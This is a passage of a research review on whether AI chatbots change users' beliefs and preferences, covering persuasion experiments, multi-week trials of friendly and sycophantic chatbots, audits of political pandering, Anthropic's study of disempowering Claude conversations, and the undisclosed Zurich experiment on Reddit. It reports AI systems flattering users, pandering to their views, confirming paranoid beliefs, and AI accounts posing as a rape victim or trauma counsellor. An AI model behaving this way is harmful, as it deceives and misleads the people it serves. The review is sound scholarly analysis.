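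The conversations reduced belief even among the most convinced fifth of participants. In the second of their new experiments, belief fell by 9.8 points among people who called the theory very important to their worldview and by 14.7 points among the rest, though this difference could be due to chance. Wardle and colleagues, by contrast, found that resistance was central to the conversations of the people most invested in a theory. Both findings can be true, because people can become a few points less confident in a theory and still reject the chatbot's conclusion. In the ordinary conversations of the first experiment, only 16.5 per cent of believers ended up thinking the theory more likely false than true.

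*Personalized to Persuade* reports that Salvi and colleagues studied debates on policy and found that personalised arguments worked on people with weak or moderate opinions but not on those with strong ones.

Believers who had heard the counter-arguments before were no more resistant, although those who had judged them weak moved somewhat less. People who scored higher on open-minded thinking moved more, but they answered the questions used to measure it about 12 days after the conversation. Some of these patterns will be due to chance in a particular sample. In one experiment, the conversations worked much better on women than on men, by 8.3 points, but there was no such difference in three others.

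Knowing about AI doesn't consistently protect people from persuasion. In Xi and colleagues' experiment on genetically modified food, among people who saw the food as risky, those with more experience of using AI were persuaded less, but those who knew more about AI were persuaded more. People in this group who trusted science more were also persuaded less. The researchers had predicted the opposite, since the chatbot was presenting the scientific consensus. Perhaps people who trust science and still worry about the food have thought about it more, but the experiment didn't test that. *Personalized to Persuade* reports that people who rated their own AI literacy highly trusted the assistant's competence less, yet followed its advice more. General knowledge of AI therefore doesn't seem to be a substitute for a warning given just before the conversation.

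Whether people give way also depends on the kind of question. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* describes an experiment by Atamer and colleagues in which 482 American adults chose what to do in an invented personal dilemma, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated. They became more confident in their choice when an AI agreed with it, but not significantly less confident when the AI disagreed. They judged the disagreeing AI to be more machine-like and worse at understanding emotions. These dilemmas had no correct answer, so the AI had few facts it could use to overcome people's doubts about it. The result also suggests that flattery, more than criticism, may have produced the gap in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, which had no neutral reply for comparison.

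### Does conversation weaken resistance?

Conversation might weaken resistance because it puts people at ease or because arguing with a machine seems pointless. It might also strengthen resistance by giving people more chances to object and so rehearse their own case. If the chance to object protected people on balance, an AI should persuade them less in conversation than with a one-way message.

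In their second experiment, with 903 people, Costello and colleagues compared the effect of a conversation to that of a single message that GPT-5.2 had tailored to the participant's stated reasons. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation, 11.8 after the message and 1.4 after a conversation about an unrelated topic. The message achieved an estimated 79 per cent of the conversation's effect, though the true figure could be anywhere from 58 to 101 per cent. The British study also found conversation more persuasive than a message, but Argyle and colleagues found little difference.

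A conversation gave people more opportunity to leave than a single message did. About 5 per cent of participants dropped out of the conversation about conspiracy theories, compared with 0.8 per cent of those who received the single message. Counting all the dropouts as having not changed their minds hardly altered the results.

Conversation could persuade more because it weakens resistance or because it supplies more evidence. Costello and colleagues separated these explanations by telling some chatbots to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments. These chatbots told more stories and appealed more to empathy over the same number of turns, but reduced belief by only 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 for the ordinary chatbot. If friendly conversation lowered people's guard by itself, these chatbots should have done better. Presenting the exchange as a debate, which might have put people on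 their guard, did not detectably weaken the effect.

The debate result seems to conflict with Tomaino's finding that people resist more when they set out to persuade the AI. However, calling a conversation a debate may not make people argue, and the experiment could reliably detect a reduction in the effect only if the effect fell by more than half.

Objecting gives the system another chance to argue. MIT Sloan reports a study of Boston Consulting Group employees who tried to check a model's suggestions for a business case. The model defended its original answer more forcefully when they challenged it harder. But a longer exchange does not always make the chatbot more persuasive. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who knew the chatbot's goal wrote slightly more messages than those who saw no label (3.4 compared with 3.0) but changed their views half as much.

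On this evidence, people can still resist persuasion in a conversation, but being able to object protects them only if they do object, and they often see no reason to argue with an AI. It is still unclear how much arguing protects them. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning some participants to state their objections, and randomly varying whether the chatbot answers them or moves on to its next prepared point.

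## Repeated-use experiments: do users' preferences change?

Most people who use a chatbot every day ask for advice, complain about work or plan an awkward conversation rather than debate with it, and any effect on what they want may take weeks to appear. Researchers study such effects by assigning people to use different chatbots for days or weeks and asking them the same questions along the way. These trials suggest that repeated use can change whom people want to turn to with personal problems. They have hardly tested whether it changes people's values, tastes or life goals.

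### Five days of relationship advice

In the Google DeepMind trial by Akbulut and colleagues, 992 people discussed their relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Depending on the group, the chatbot had a survey profile of the participant, a memory of the earlier sessions, or no personal information.

Most of the changes occurred in all three groups. After each session, participants chose one of seven pictures to show how close they felt to the chatbot. Their ratings rose by 0.15 points per session, or about 0.6 over the week, and averaged 4.22 with the profile, 4.18 with the memory and 4.16 with neither. Participants in every group also came to find the chatbot more competent and more useful. Both personalised groups gave their chatbot much higher ratings than the control group did for how well it knew them, so they did notice the personalisation.

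The trial also tested whether people became too willing to accept the AI's suggestions. After the last session, participants listed up to 20 uses for a paperclip and expected a bonus for each valid one. An AI assistant offered ten workable ideas, such as changing a phone's SIM card, and ten impossible ones, such as extending a wifi signal. Neither personalised group copied more of the impossible ideas than the control group. The memory group copied on average about half an idea more from the workable list, but this is not evidence of over-reliance, because those suggestions were good, and it was one of many exploratory comparisons.

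Participants in all groups described their conversations as deeper and more intimate as the week went on, with no difference between groups. However, a model's count of the personal statements in their messages rose faster in the memory group (by 0.25 per session) than in the control group (by 0.16). The extra statements were mostly opinions and personal experiences. The average count over the week was 3.34 in the memory group and 3.04 in the control group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. If the difference is real, a chatbot that remembers more could prompt people to tell it more, which would give it more to remember.

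The researchers planned for 380 people per group, enough to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations, and ended with about 330. Large effects of personalisation over five days are therefore unlikely, but the trial could have missed small ones.

### Comfort with human advisers

Before and after the trial, participants rated how comfortable they would be asking a chatbot, an acquaintance, a friend or an expert, such as a therapist, for advice on personal issues. Akbulut and colleagues report that comfort with the human advisers fell in the control and memory groups, but that the survey group stayed as comfortable with friends and experts as before. Relative to comfort with chatbots, the survey group's advantage over the control group was 0.30 points out of 7 for experts and 0.25 for friends, though the difference for friends was not quite significant.

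They suggest that a chatbot drawing on a large profile seems obviously machine-like and so makes a poor substitute for a person, whereas one that remembers yesterday's conversation seems more human. But comfort with human advisers also fell in the control group, whose chatbot remembered nothing, so memory cannot be the main reason for the fall.

It isn't clear that talking to an AI was the reason either, because everyone in the trial talked to one. On two of the five days, participants discussed a relationship that drained them or a time when somebody had hurt them, which might make anyone less keen to confide in others. A group that wrote about the same topics in a diary would have shown how much of the change came from the topics. The same problem applies to the rise in closeness and usefulness, and to the finding that participants became more accepting of people having friendships with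 chatbots or telling them intimate things.

The wording of the questions also changed. Those in the first survey were about "an AI chatbot", with ChatGPT and Gemini as examples, and those in the last were about the chatbot the participant had just used for five days. Someone could rate that chatbot more highly without feeling any differently about chatbots in general.

At the end of the trial, participants were more comfortable with the chatbot than with friends (by 0.62 points), experts (0.66) or acquaintances (1.26), after adjustment for their first answers. These figures do not measure how far comfort with people fell, because the adjustment removes only about 55 per cent of any initial difference. If participants had started 2 points more comfortable with chatbots than with acquaintances and nothing had changed, the adjusted gap would still be 0.9 points.

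### The dip in the first session

After the first session, participants in both personalised groups were less willing than the control group to say they would act on the chatbot's advice. The difference was 0.34 points out of 7 in the memory group and 0.39 in the survey group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this may have been reactance, because a system that seems to know people before building any rapport can feel presumptuous.

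That cannot explain the result in the memory group, whose chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. But this chatbot had the same general personalisation instructions as the survey group's, and Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that these may explain the dip. The instructions called for very few generic responses. They also required the chatbot to match the user's tone and not to escalate the emotion, neither of which the published control instructions mention. Any of these instructions could have made the advice less appealing.

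The memory group's first session in effect tested the instructions without any personal data. The survey group was only 0.05 points less willing to act on the advice than that group, so the profile itself may have made almost no difference. By the fifth session, the gap between the survey and control groups had narrowed to about 0.2 points.

### Five minutes with a person or an AI

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human conversation partners, which the DeepMind trial did not do. The researchers asked Americans to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather talk about it with an AI or with another participant. They then randomly assigned each person to one or the other, regardless of their preference, and told them which it was. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o in one experiment and Anthropic's Claude Opus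 4.6 in the next. The AI and the human listeners received the same instruction to be supportive and empathetic.

After five minutes of typed conversation, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for their next significant emotional experience, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person. The difference appeared whether people had originally wanted an AI or a human. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that an earlier experience influences later choices.

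They emphasise the pull towards AI, but the numbers in each group suggest that the human conversations did more to change people's choices.

| Conversation partner | Chose AI beforehand | Chose AI for next time | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (529 people) | 67.7% | 70.1% | +2.4 points |
| Another participant (415 people) | 62.2% | 45.5% | −16.7 points |

The AI group was already 5.5 points more favourable to AI. Most of the final gap came from people who talked to a stranger and then wanted to do so again. The comparison over time is rough, because the first question offered "another participant" and the second "a human stranger", and because no group went without a conversation. But it does not suggest that a short talk with an AI draws many people away from human company.

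People's expectations help explain the result. Those who chose an AI beforehand mainly expected it to be less judgemental than a person. After talking to a person, participants rated their partner as less judgemental than they had expected, by 1.23 points on a 7-point scale. Those who talked to an AI rated it 1.07 points more emotionally supportive than they had expected. People who had wanted a human and got one rated the support 0.69 points lower than they had expected. The human listeners wrote about 15 words per turn, and the AI wrote 57.

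Talking to an AI was clearly better than talking to a human only for people who had wanted an AI. Those who had wanted a human but got an AI were more satisfied than people who talked to a human, but they did not find the conversation significantly more enjoyable or empathetic. Another model rated the AI's messages as equally empathetic whether people had wanted an AI or a human. People's initial preference seems to have changed how they experienced the same kind of reply.

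Participants made their second choice straight after the conversation, so the effect could have worn off within a day.

### A month with ChatGPT

Shi and colleagues ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI in which 981 participants used ChatGPT, with GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. On the first and last days, participants said whether they would prefer a chatbot, a human or both for venting or talking about personal issues.

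| Conversations | Chose AI, before and after | Chose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Members of the non-personal group also used a chatbot daily and answered the same questions twice, yet their preferences barely changed, so familiarity with ChatGPT is not enough to explain the change in the personal group. After adjustment for first answers, the odds of choosing AI at the end were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group.

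Shi and colleagues conclude that preferences changed only when conversations turned personal, but the open-ended group's results complicate this. A model classified about 10 per cent of that group's conversations as emotional support, compared with 43 per cent in the personal group, yet the open-ended group's preference for AI rose almost as much. The fall in its preference for humans did not differ significantly from that in the non-personal group. A few personal conversations may be enough to raise preference for AI, or people who can use a chatbot for whatever they like may come to think better of it in general.

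*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same trial to argue that people often get into emotional conversations without meaning to. For example, someone might ask for help with a tense email and end up venting about the colleague who will receive it. The trial's best evidence for this comes from the open-ended group, since nobody told its members to discuss their feelings. But the trial did not record whether they had intended to.

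Before the month began, the personal group was already 11 points more likely than the non-personal group to choose AI. If each group had about 330 members, random assignment alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. The gap may have arisen because only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled are in the analysis. The rest dropped out, missed too many tasks or failed other requirements, and the people excluded from one group may have differed from those excluded from another. Adjusting for participants' first answers helps, but it can't correct for every such difference.

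Shi and colleagues also looked for features of the conversations that predicted a preference for AI. The strongest predictor was how often ChatGPT validated the user's feelings, and how often users shared problems was nearly as strong. This fits the idea that emotional engagement changes preferences, but the causation could run the other way, since people who are starting to prefer AI may confide in it more and so receive more validation.

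After a month of personal conversations, 72 per cent of that group still chose a human. People could choose both, so some of the rise in AI's popularity reflects people adding a source of support rather than replacing friends.

### When the chatbot tries to be a friend

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) kept the amount of use the same and varied the chatbot's manner. The study recruited 2,028 British adults for four weeks of short conversations every weekday. Some participants talked to a relationship-seeking chatbot, which joked, claimed feelings and experiences of its own, and showed interest in the user. Others talked to a cold, formal one.

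The researchers controlled this with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the internal activity of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B model as it wrote. In simplified form,

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's normal activity at one layer, v is the direction associated with relationship-seeking, and λ sets the strength of the steering. The chatbot was most relationship-seeking at λ = 1, behaved normally at 0 and was coldest at −1. This method gave finer control than written instructions, and users could not undo it by asking the chatbot to behave differently. The researchers also randomly varied whether people discussed emotional topics or British policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

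Users found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging at first, by 11 points out of 100, but the advantage had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. They had come to find those versions less engaging and the colder ones more so. If the trend continued in a straight line, the advantage would disappear after about 30 sessions. A developer who compared the two styles in a single conversation, as is common when collecting ratings for training, would overestimate how much people would like the relationship-seeking style in the long run. Users never rated the relationship-seeking versions as more helpful.

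Yet people who had used them were more likely to want AI companionship in future. On a 100-point scale from "I will never do this" to "I will certainly do this", they ended 5.8 points higher than people who had used the cold versions, after adjustment for their answers a month earlier. The effect was strongest at a moderate dose of about 0.5. Discussing emotional topics instead of policy also raised this intention, by 7.5 points.

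In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session, and most of them answered the same question about a month later. Their answers then differed by only 1.3 points between friendly and cold chatbots, which could be due to chance. So repeated use seems to matter for this preference. This result is also a reason not to assume that the choices people made after five minutes in Shi and colleagues' experiments would have lasted.

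Kirk and colleagues describe the pattern as liking and wanting diverging, as they can in addiction. Their main measure of wanting was how sad people felt each week that their conversations were over. This sadness rose in all groups, and slightly faster among those with a friendly chatbot. But the increase came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may partly be ordinary sadness at something ending.

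The researchers also sorted people by the direction of their individual trends and found that 23 per cent came to like the chatbot less while becoming sadder to stop using it. They estimate that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a friendly chatbot instead of a cold one. Random variation in ratings would put some people in this group, and the general rise in the last week would add more. The difference between friendly and cold chatbots was modest, but it is better evidence than the 23 per cent figure.

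After four weeks, the friendly chatbots had not detectably improved people's emotional or social health. People who discussed emotional topics ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed policy, a slight difference. Comparison with the single-session study suggests that the policy discussions had helped a little and the emotional ones had not, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

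Giving the chatbot a memory made little difference, as in the DeepMind trial. Participants did notice the memory, rating how far the chatbot seemed to remember earlier conversations at 84 out of 100 with it and 33 without. Memory increased how much people saw the chatbot as a friend by 3 points, while a friendly manner increased it by 14. Even chatbots without a memory seemed to remember more if they were friendly. These results weaken the case for limiting memory between sessions in emotionally supportive conversations, which Shi and colleagues propose in their second paper, because the chatbot's manner seems to matter more than its memory.

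### Three weeks of agreement

Chatbots that agree with users may also affect whom those users want to turn to. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about situations in which agreement might do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The chatbots were all versions of GPT-4o and had no memory of earlier conversations.

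The neutral chatbot provides a comparison that Cheng and colleagues' single-session experiments lacked, since they compared flattery only with criticism. The researchers created it by having the model write an ordinary reply and then remove any language that validated or affirmed the user.

Each week, participants said how inclined they were to seek advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. They still leaned towards friends and family, but by 0.37 points less (out of 7) with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. This difference appeared in the first week and persisted. Feeling understood by the chatbot statistically accounted for over half of it, while greater certainty about their own views did not help to explain it.

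Ibrahim and colleagues describe users as becoming nearly as likely to seek advice from a sycophantic AI as from people close to them, but the trial does not show how much either chatbot group changed. The group with no chatbot took only the first and last surveys, so it provides no comparison for advice-seeking, which was measured weekly. The first survey also covered AI chatbots in general, whereas the weekly ones covered the participant's own chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot may have made people keener to ask an AI for advice, or the neutral one may have put them off. The neutral chatbot had every kind word removed, so it was probably colder than the ones people normally use.

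People with the sycophantic chatbot were also a little less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent as much time with others as before and did not feel significantly less understood by them. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other humans than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, but in the sycophantic group the difference was only 0.13 points. That narrower gap statistically explained about 40 per cent of the effect on satisfaction. The analysis is correlational, so it is only a hint that an easy source of understanding makes other people seem worse by comparison.

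In a separate experiment, 500 people had three brief exchanges with each of the three chatbots, which were unlabelled, and then chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6 per cent of the time. People who picked it tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Learning from experience or being shaped by it

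A preference can change because a person's beliefs about an option change or because their tastes do. Someone who tries a new restaurant and likes it will probably go back, mostly because they have learned something about the restaurant. Most people wouldn't call that manipulation. But if the food is so salty that home cooking starts to taste bland, the restaurant has also changed their taste, which affects how they judge other meals.

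Much of what Shi and colleagues found looks like learning. People were wrong about how judgemental a stranger would be and how supportive an AI would be, and a conversation corrected both expectations. Their later choices shifted in line with this new information, but they may have cared about support and judgement as much as before.

What people learn from using a chatbot can still mislead them. Users who receive a kind reply learn how it feels to get one, but not whether the advice will work or whether the chatbot would say the same to anybody. Someone who feels deeply understood by a sycophantic chatbot has a reason to return to it, but that reason may rest partly on a false belief about why it agrees. Researchers could test this by telling users afterwards that the chatbot was instructed to take their side, then asking again whom they would turn to.

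The trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closer to showing that a chatbot's behaviour can shape preferences, because everyone had the same amount of practice with an AI. People with a friendly chatbot wanted more AI companionship in future, even though they found it no more helpful and enjoyed it less over time. Yet learning could explain some of this too, since these people had found out that an AI can be good company, while those with a cold chatbot might have concluded that it can't. The researchers could have reduced this difference by letting everybody try both kinds at the end before asking what they wanted. Any remaining difference in preferences would be harder to explain as a lack of information.

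People in the sycophantic group saw others as much as before but enjoyed it slightly less, much as someone used to restaurant food might find home cooking bland. If another trial replicates this result, it would be better evidence that the chatbot shaped users' preferences than their preference for the chatbot itself, because it concerns how people value something outside the conversation.

By contrast, when people chose between three unlabelled chatbots, many liked sycophancy almost immediately. Training a chatbot on users' approval could make it sycophantic by satisfying a taste they already have, without first having to create that taste over weeks of use.

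### Opinions, values and life goals

Repeated conversations with AI about public issues seem to change people's convictions little. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italians hold four weekly conversations about climate change, health misinformation or maths anxiety. Each person discussed one topic with one of four AI models throughout. After every conversation, participants rated on 100-point scales how strongly they held their initial view and how much the chatbot had changed it.

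Participants who began highly convinced rarely became much less so. Their ratings of how much the chatbot had changed their minds varied more from person to person, and those who trusted AI more tended to report larger changes. The paper's title overstates this finding by presenting it as proof that only susceptible people can be persuaded. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, and people who trust AI may simply be more willing to say that a chatbot influenced them. Conviction ratings measure how firmly someone holds a view, so they could also miss a change in the view itself.

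The results are compatible with the much larger shifts in the British study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which measured agreement with the policy each chatbot argued for. Carrillo and colleagues also encouraged people to challenge the chatbot, by offering ready-made replies they could use to ask whether it was sure or tell it it was wrong.

About half of the participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial discussed British policies for a month with a chatbot that argued in favour of them. The researchers recorded support for each policy before and after the conversation, but the effects they report concern people's attachment to AI and their beliefs about it. After a month, people who had used a friendly chatbot scored 4.9 points higher out of 100 on the belief that AI is actually conscious or has feelings than people who had used a cold one. A single session had no detectable effect on this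 belief.

None of these trials followed what people bought, read or watched, so they cannot show whether a chatbot gradually changes consumer tastes. They also provide almost no evidence about deeper preferences. Akbulut and colleagues collected the baseline data needed for a first test. In their intake survey, they asked how important people found ten broad values, such as tradition, security and independence, and also asked about moral principles and goals for the next five years, from careers to volunteering. But they did not repeat these questions after the five days.

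Five days was probably too short to change anyone's values, but the longer trials could easily have included questions about them. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, a trial needs about 1,600 people in each of two groups, or about 560 if people's first and last answers correlate at 0.8. Kirk and colleagues assigned about 800 people each to relationship-seeking and cold chatbots, so a trial of that size could have detected a small change in values.

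## Observation of deployed systems: is it happening outside the laboratory?

In most of the trials described so far, researchers chose the chatbot and wrote its instructions. In ordinary life, people choose their own chatbot, ask it what they like and stop when they want. Researchers can study this use by posing as users, by analysing records of real conversations, or by looking for results such as unexpected votes. These methods cover behaviour that paid experiments miss, but they usually lack a control group.

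### Audits with simulated users

In an audit, researchers send prepared messages to a chatbot and examine its answers. *AI Pandering* (2026) used this method to test whether ChatGPT and xAI's Grok describe politics differently to people with different views. Language models played users with political personas and discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with the chatbots over several turns, without ever stating their ideology.

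The chatbots' confidence in identical facts and the news sources they recommended varied with the persona. They moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations. A chatbot that drifted at random would do so about half the time, so 90 per cent is strong evidence of pandering and 60 per cent is much weaker evidence. The pattern was clearest with extreme personas, and some replies encouraged users to act on their views.

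In the political experiments, chatbots adapted their arguments to change people's minds. Pandering would more likely make people more certain of their existing views, as flattery did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal disputes. But the audit had no human participants, so it measured only what the chatbots wrote.

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for persuasion that nobody had asked for. They turned 40 popular Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge into opening questions. Models playing users then continued the conversations in 15 styles, from venting to arguing, while five other models answered. The answering model had only minimal instructions in some of the 6,000 conversations and was told to be persuasive in others.

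When the models were given minimal instructions, 7,654 of their 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63.4 per cent of 372 highly rated human comments on the same posts. The models' most common technique was the logical appeal, which appeared in 68.9 per cent of their replies and 22.6 per cent of the human comments. The human comments used negative emotion and personal experience more than the models' replies did.

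These numbers look alarming mainly because the definition is so wide. Any reply that gives a reason for its advice can count as a logical appeal, and a measure that flags almost every reply cannot distinguish a pushy chatbot from a helpful one. Poungpeth and colleagues caution that finding a technique in a message does not mean the message persuades.

The comparison between the two sets of instructions is more informative. Models told to persuade used framing (presenting facts from a particular angle) 18.4 percentage points more often than models without that instruction. They invited users to reflect in 3.7 per cent of replies, compared with about 21 per cent. Everyday replies therefore probably left more of the thinking to users than replies in most persuasion experiments.

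### Accurate summaries that change opinions

Framing can influence readers even when every statement is true. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised experiment with 1,912 Americans. Participants read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia summaries, while others read accurate summaries by GPT-4o, which was given either no political instructions or instructions that produced a liberal or conservative slant. All participants then rated their views on related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate, from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

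Readers of the ordinary GPT-4o summaries averaged 3.57, compared with 3.47 for readers of Wikipedia, a difference of 2.5 percentage points when the scale is converted to 0–100. The deliberately liberal summaries had about twice that effect. The conservative summaries had about the same size of effect as the ordinary ones, but in the opposite direction.

The result for the ordinary summaries is the most relevant to everyday use, but it is fragile. It was statistically significant for all readers together but not for liberals, moderates or conservatives separately, and a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect within each group. GPT-4o's version left readers slightly more liberal than Wikipedia's did, but Wikipedia is not a neutral baseline, so the experiment does not show which of the two was slanted.

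The researchers deliberately chose obscure events. Karell told PsyPost that summaries of the September 11 attacks would probably have had no effect, because people already hold firm views about them (Dolan, 2026, *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*). In the press release *AI's hidden bias* (AlphaGalileo), Karell calls the effects modest but suggests they could compound for people who often ask chatbots for facts. That is possible, but the experiment measured opinions only once, straight after participants read the summaries.

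### Records of real conversations

European data protection law lets people obtain a copy of the data a company holds about them. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Dash and colleagues, 2026) used this right to collect 825,000 ChatGPT interactions from 300 volunteers, an average of 2,750 each. Over time the volunteers brought ChatGPT a wider range of problems, including more about health and mental health. They also disclosed more personal information and more often treated it as a companion. The number of conversations in which they followed an unprompted suggestion from ChatGPT quadrupled, rising most clearly after the release of GPT-4o.

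This need not mean that the volunteers became more likely to follow a suggestion when they got one. Suppose ChatGPT made suggestions in 10 of every 100 conversations at first and in 40 later, and people followed a suggestion in half of those conversations in both periods. The number of conversations in which they followed one would still rise from 5 to 20. Many suggestions may also have been trivial, such as an offer to turn notes into a table.

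*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study from Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It looked for "situational disempowerment", in which a person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

A transcript rarely shows what a user truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They had Claude models rate this potential in each conversation from "none" to "severe". For example, a chatbot has severe potential to distort a user's beliefs if it confirms their belief in a government plot, and to distort their value judgements if it becomes their only source of moral guidance. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as users expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

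| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements, or actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% each |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs that a user's value judgements had been distorted | None found |

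At the first rate, a chatbot that held 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development.

Claude distorted beliefs far more often by agreeing with what users already suspected than by inventing facts, which it seldom did. Users then built on its agreement and asked for more. In one group of conversations, Claude treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof that people were spying on the user, using words such as "CONFIRMED". In another, users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and many immediately regretted it because the messages did not feel like their own.

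The percentages are rough. Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale had only four levels. False alarms can also inflate the rates of rare events. If the system wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05 per cent, about two thirds of the figure for distorted beliefs. The system will also miss some cases, because many people who regret following a chatbot's advice will never go back and tell it.

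Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment were more likely than average to receive a thumbs-up, as were those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. A thumbs-up was much less likely when users had acted against their own values, partly because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret.

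These ratings come from real users and fit the theoretical example of Bob, who rates conspiracy content highly once he believes in it. They don't show that Claude persuaded anyone, because many of these users probably held their beliefs already and simply liked that Claude agreed. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more sceptical one.

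Whether training turns such ratings into behaviour depends on what else the developer rewards. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Claude wrote up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, and the reward model picked the best. Giving it more replies to choose from barely changed how often the chosen reply was disempowering. This reward model therefore neither strongly favoured such replies, as users appeared to, nor strongly penalised them. Users' ratings had a more direct influence on the training of OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update.

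In the rated conversations, the potential for disempowerment rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, shortly after new Claude models came out. The new models may have contributed, but users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the people who leave ratings may have changed. The researchers could not tell these explanations apart.

Researchers can use records such as these to measure how often a pattern occurs, which subjects it clusters around and whether it is becoming more common, but not to determine what people would have believed or done otherwise. Somebody who asks Claude whether the neighbours are spying on them already suspects it, and might have found support for the suspicion on a web forum instead. A developer could test this by giving some users, chosen at random and with their consent, a version that questions such claims, and then surveying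 both groups some months later. Meta's test of "Love" reactions shows that a company can run such a comparison on a live chatbot, although the test measured reactions rather than beliefs.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran a randomised experiment on people who were using Reddit as usual, without telling them. It took place on r/ChangeMyView, a forum with almost 4 million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to change their view. Posters who change their minds, even partly, award the successful commenter a "delta". AI-run accounts commented on 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025, according to *Can AI Change Your View?*, an extended abstract the researchers wrote before the experiment became public.

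They randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models were given only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their last 100 posts and comments. In the third condition, a model trained on earlier delta-winning comments wrote in the forum's style. For every post, the system drafted 16 replies, and another model picked one through a knockout tournament. The system posted the winning reply after a delay, usually around 15 minutes.

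| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13 to 25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12 to 23% |
| AI, in the forum's style | 9% | 5 to 14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2 to 3% |

Personalisation made almost no difference, as in the large British study, but with about 160 posts in each condition, the true effect could be anywhere from about −7 to +10 percentage points. The personalisation also differed from any in the survey experiments, because the system inferred people's traits from what they had written for other purposes.

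The gap between AI and human commenters is much larger, but the researchers did not randomise that comparison. Human users comment for many reasons and don't pick the best of 16 drafts. The analysis also covers only 478 posts, because the researchers excluded those that were later deleted, more than half of the total. If posters who disliked the AI's comments were more likely to delete their posts, the success rates are too high. Posters can also award a delta as a public courtesy as well as to record a changed mind. Still, unlike participants in most laboratory studies, these posters were not paid and did not know they were being studied.

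They had not consented either. The university's ethics committee approved the study, and according to the abstract, a researcher checked every comment for harmful content and the forum would be told of the experiment afterwards. But some of the accounts used false identities. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) lists an AI posing as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor and a third as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. An invented life story can persuade readers who have no way to check it, so some of the measured success may be due to deception rather than reasoning.

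The forum's moderators, whose rules banned undisclosed AI comments, told members about the experiment in April 2025 and complained to the university. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The team decided not to publish, so the results have never appeared as a full paper and other researchers have had little chance to check them. According to the abstract, during the four months no member raised concerns that the comments came from an AI.

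### Tadepalli's case that persuasion is missing

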